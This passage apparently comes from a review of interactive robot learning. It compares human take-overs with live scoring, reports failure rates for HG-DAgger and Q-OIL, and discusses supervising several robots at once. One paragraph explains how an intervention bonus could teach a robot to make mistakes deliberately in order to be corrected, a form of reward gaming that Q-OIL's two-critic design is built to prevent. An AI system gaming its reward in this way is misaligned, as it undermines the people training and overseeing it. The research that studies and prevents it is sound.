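On a simulated highway with a person supervising, 34% of the car's runs ended in failure, such as a crash or leaving the road, compared with 85% for HG-DAgger and 83% for learning from a similar number of clip comparisons. A method that penalized the steps before each take-over without allowing for delay failed on every run. The improvement over HG-DAgger was smaller in the other two driving tasks. Failures fell from 36% to 24% at a roundabout and from 45% to 40% at an intersection.

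### Rewarding the robot for being corrected

In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) had eight participants supervise a simulated robot arm to study when people take over. Participants usually stepped in after the robot had stopped making progress for a while, rather than after a single bad action. Their corrections were useful but imperfect, and sometimes followed a different plan from the robot's, such as grasping an object from the other side.

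Copying such corrections closely could therefore limit the robot's performance. Q-OIL, published in November 2026, instead gives the robot a bonus for each step under the person's control, which encourages it to try similar actions. But an ordinary learning algorithm would pass some of this bonus back to the mistake that caused the take-over. With a bonus of 0.5 and a discount factor of 0.9, the action just before the take-over would gain 0.45, and the robot might learn to make mistakes to be corrected. This resembles the positive circuits that Knox and Stone found.

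Q-OIL avoids the problem with two critics. One learns the value of actions from the task's reward alone. The other, which guides the policy, moves its estimates towards

r + b + γQ(s′, a′),

where r is the task's reward, b is the bonus and Q is the first critic's estimate for the next step. Since that estimate contains no bonuses, the mistake gains nothing. The bonus also matters less as the robot improves and the person steps in less often. When the researchers removed this separation, performance fell as they increased the bonus.

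Q-OIL had success rates 10% to 50% higher than the other intervention methods on three tasks with a real robot arm, and needed almost 30% less human effort. A two-armed robot trained with Q-OIL put a bottle in the side pocket of a backpack in 50% of attempts, compared with none for the best competing method. One person supervised the three single-arm tasks, so the results may depend on how that person corrected the robot. Teegavarapu and colleagues did not compare Q-OIL with live scoring.

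### When scoring is still the better choice

Scoring has a clear advantage when the trainer cannot control the robot's body. Zhu and colleagues used a simulated expert for the humanoid because people found the robot too difficult to control, but a person could still tell whether it was walking or falling over. Chisari and colleagues' trainers likewise needed a way to mark bad movements they could not correct.

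Scoring also works when the trainer doesn't know the right action but can recognise a good result, as with most of Deep TAMER's Bowling trainers. Most comparisons of scoring with recommendations leave this case out. Bignold and colleagues explained the solution to everyone beforehand, and Feigh and Krening note that people usually knew the best route in the game they studied. A fairer test would use a task that people can judge but not perform, and give them the same amount of time with each kind of input.

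The case for scoring is less certain when one person watches several robots. A take-over occupies the person with one robot, and another may need help in the meantime. If four robots each need correcting a fifth of the time, independently of one another, at least two will need it at the same moment 18% of the time. A score takes an instant, but the trainer has to indicate which robot it is for, and that robot may keep making the mistake. In Ji and colleagues' team of robots, those waiting for help had a simple rule to follow.
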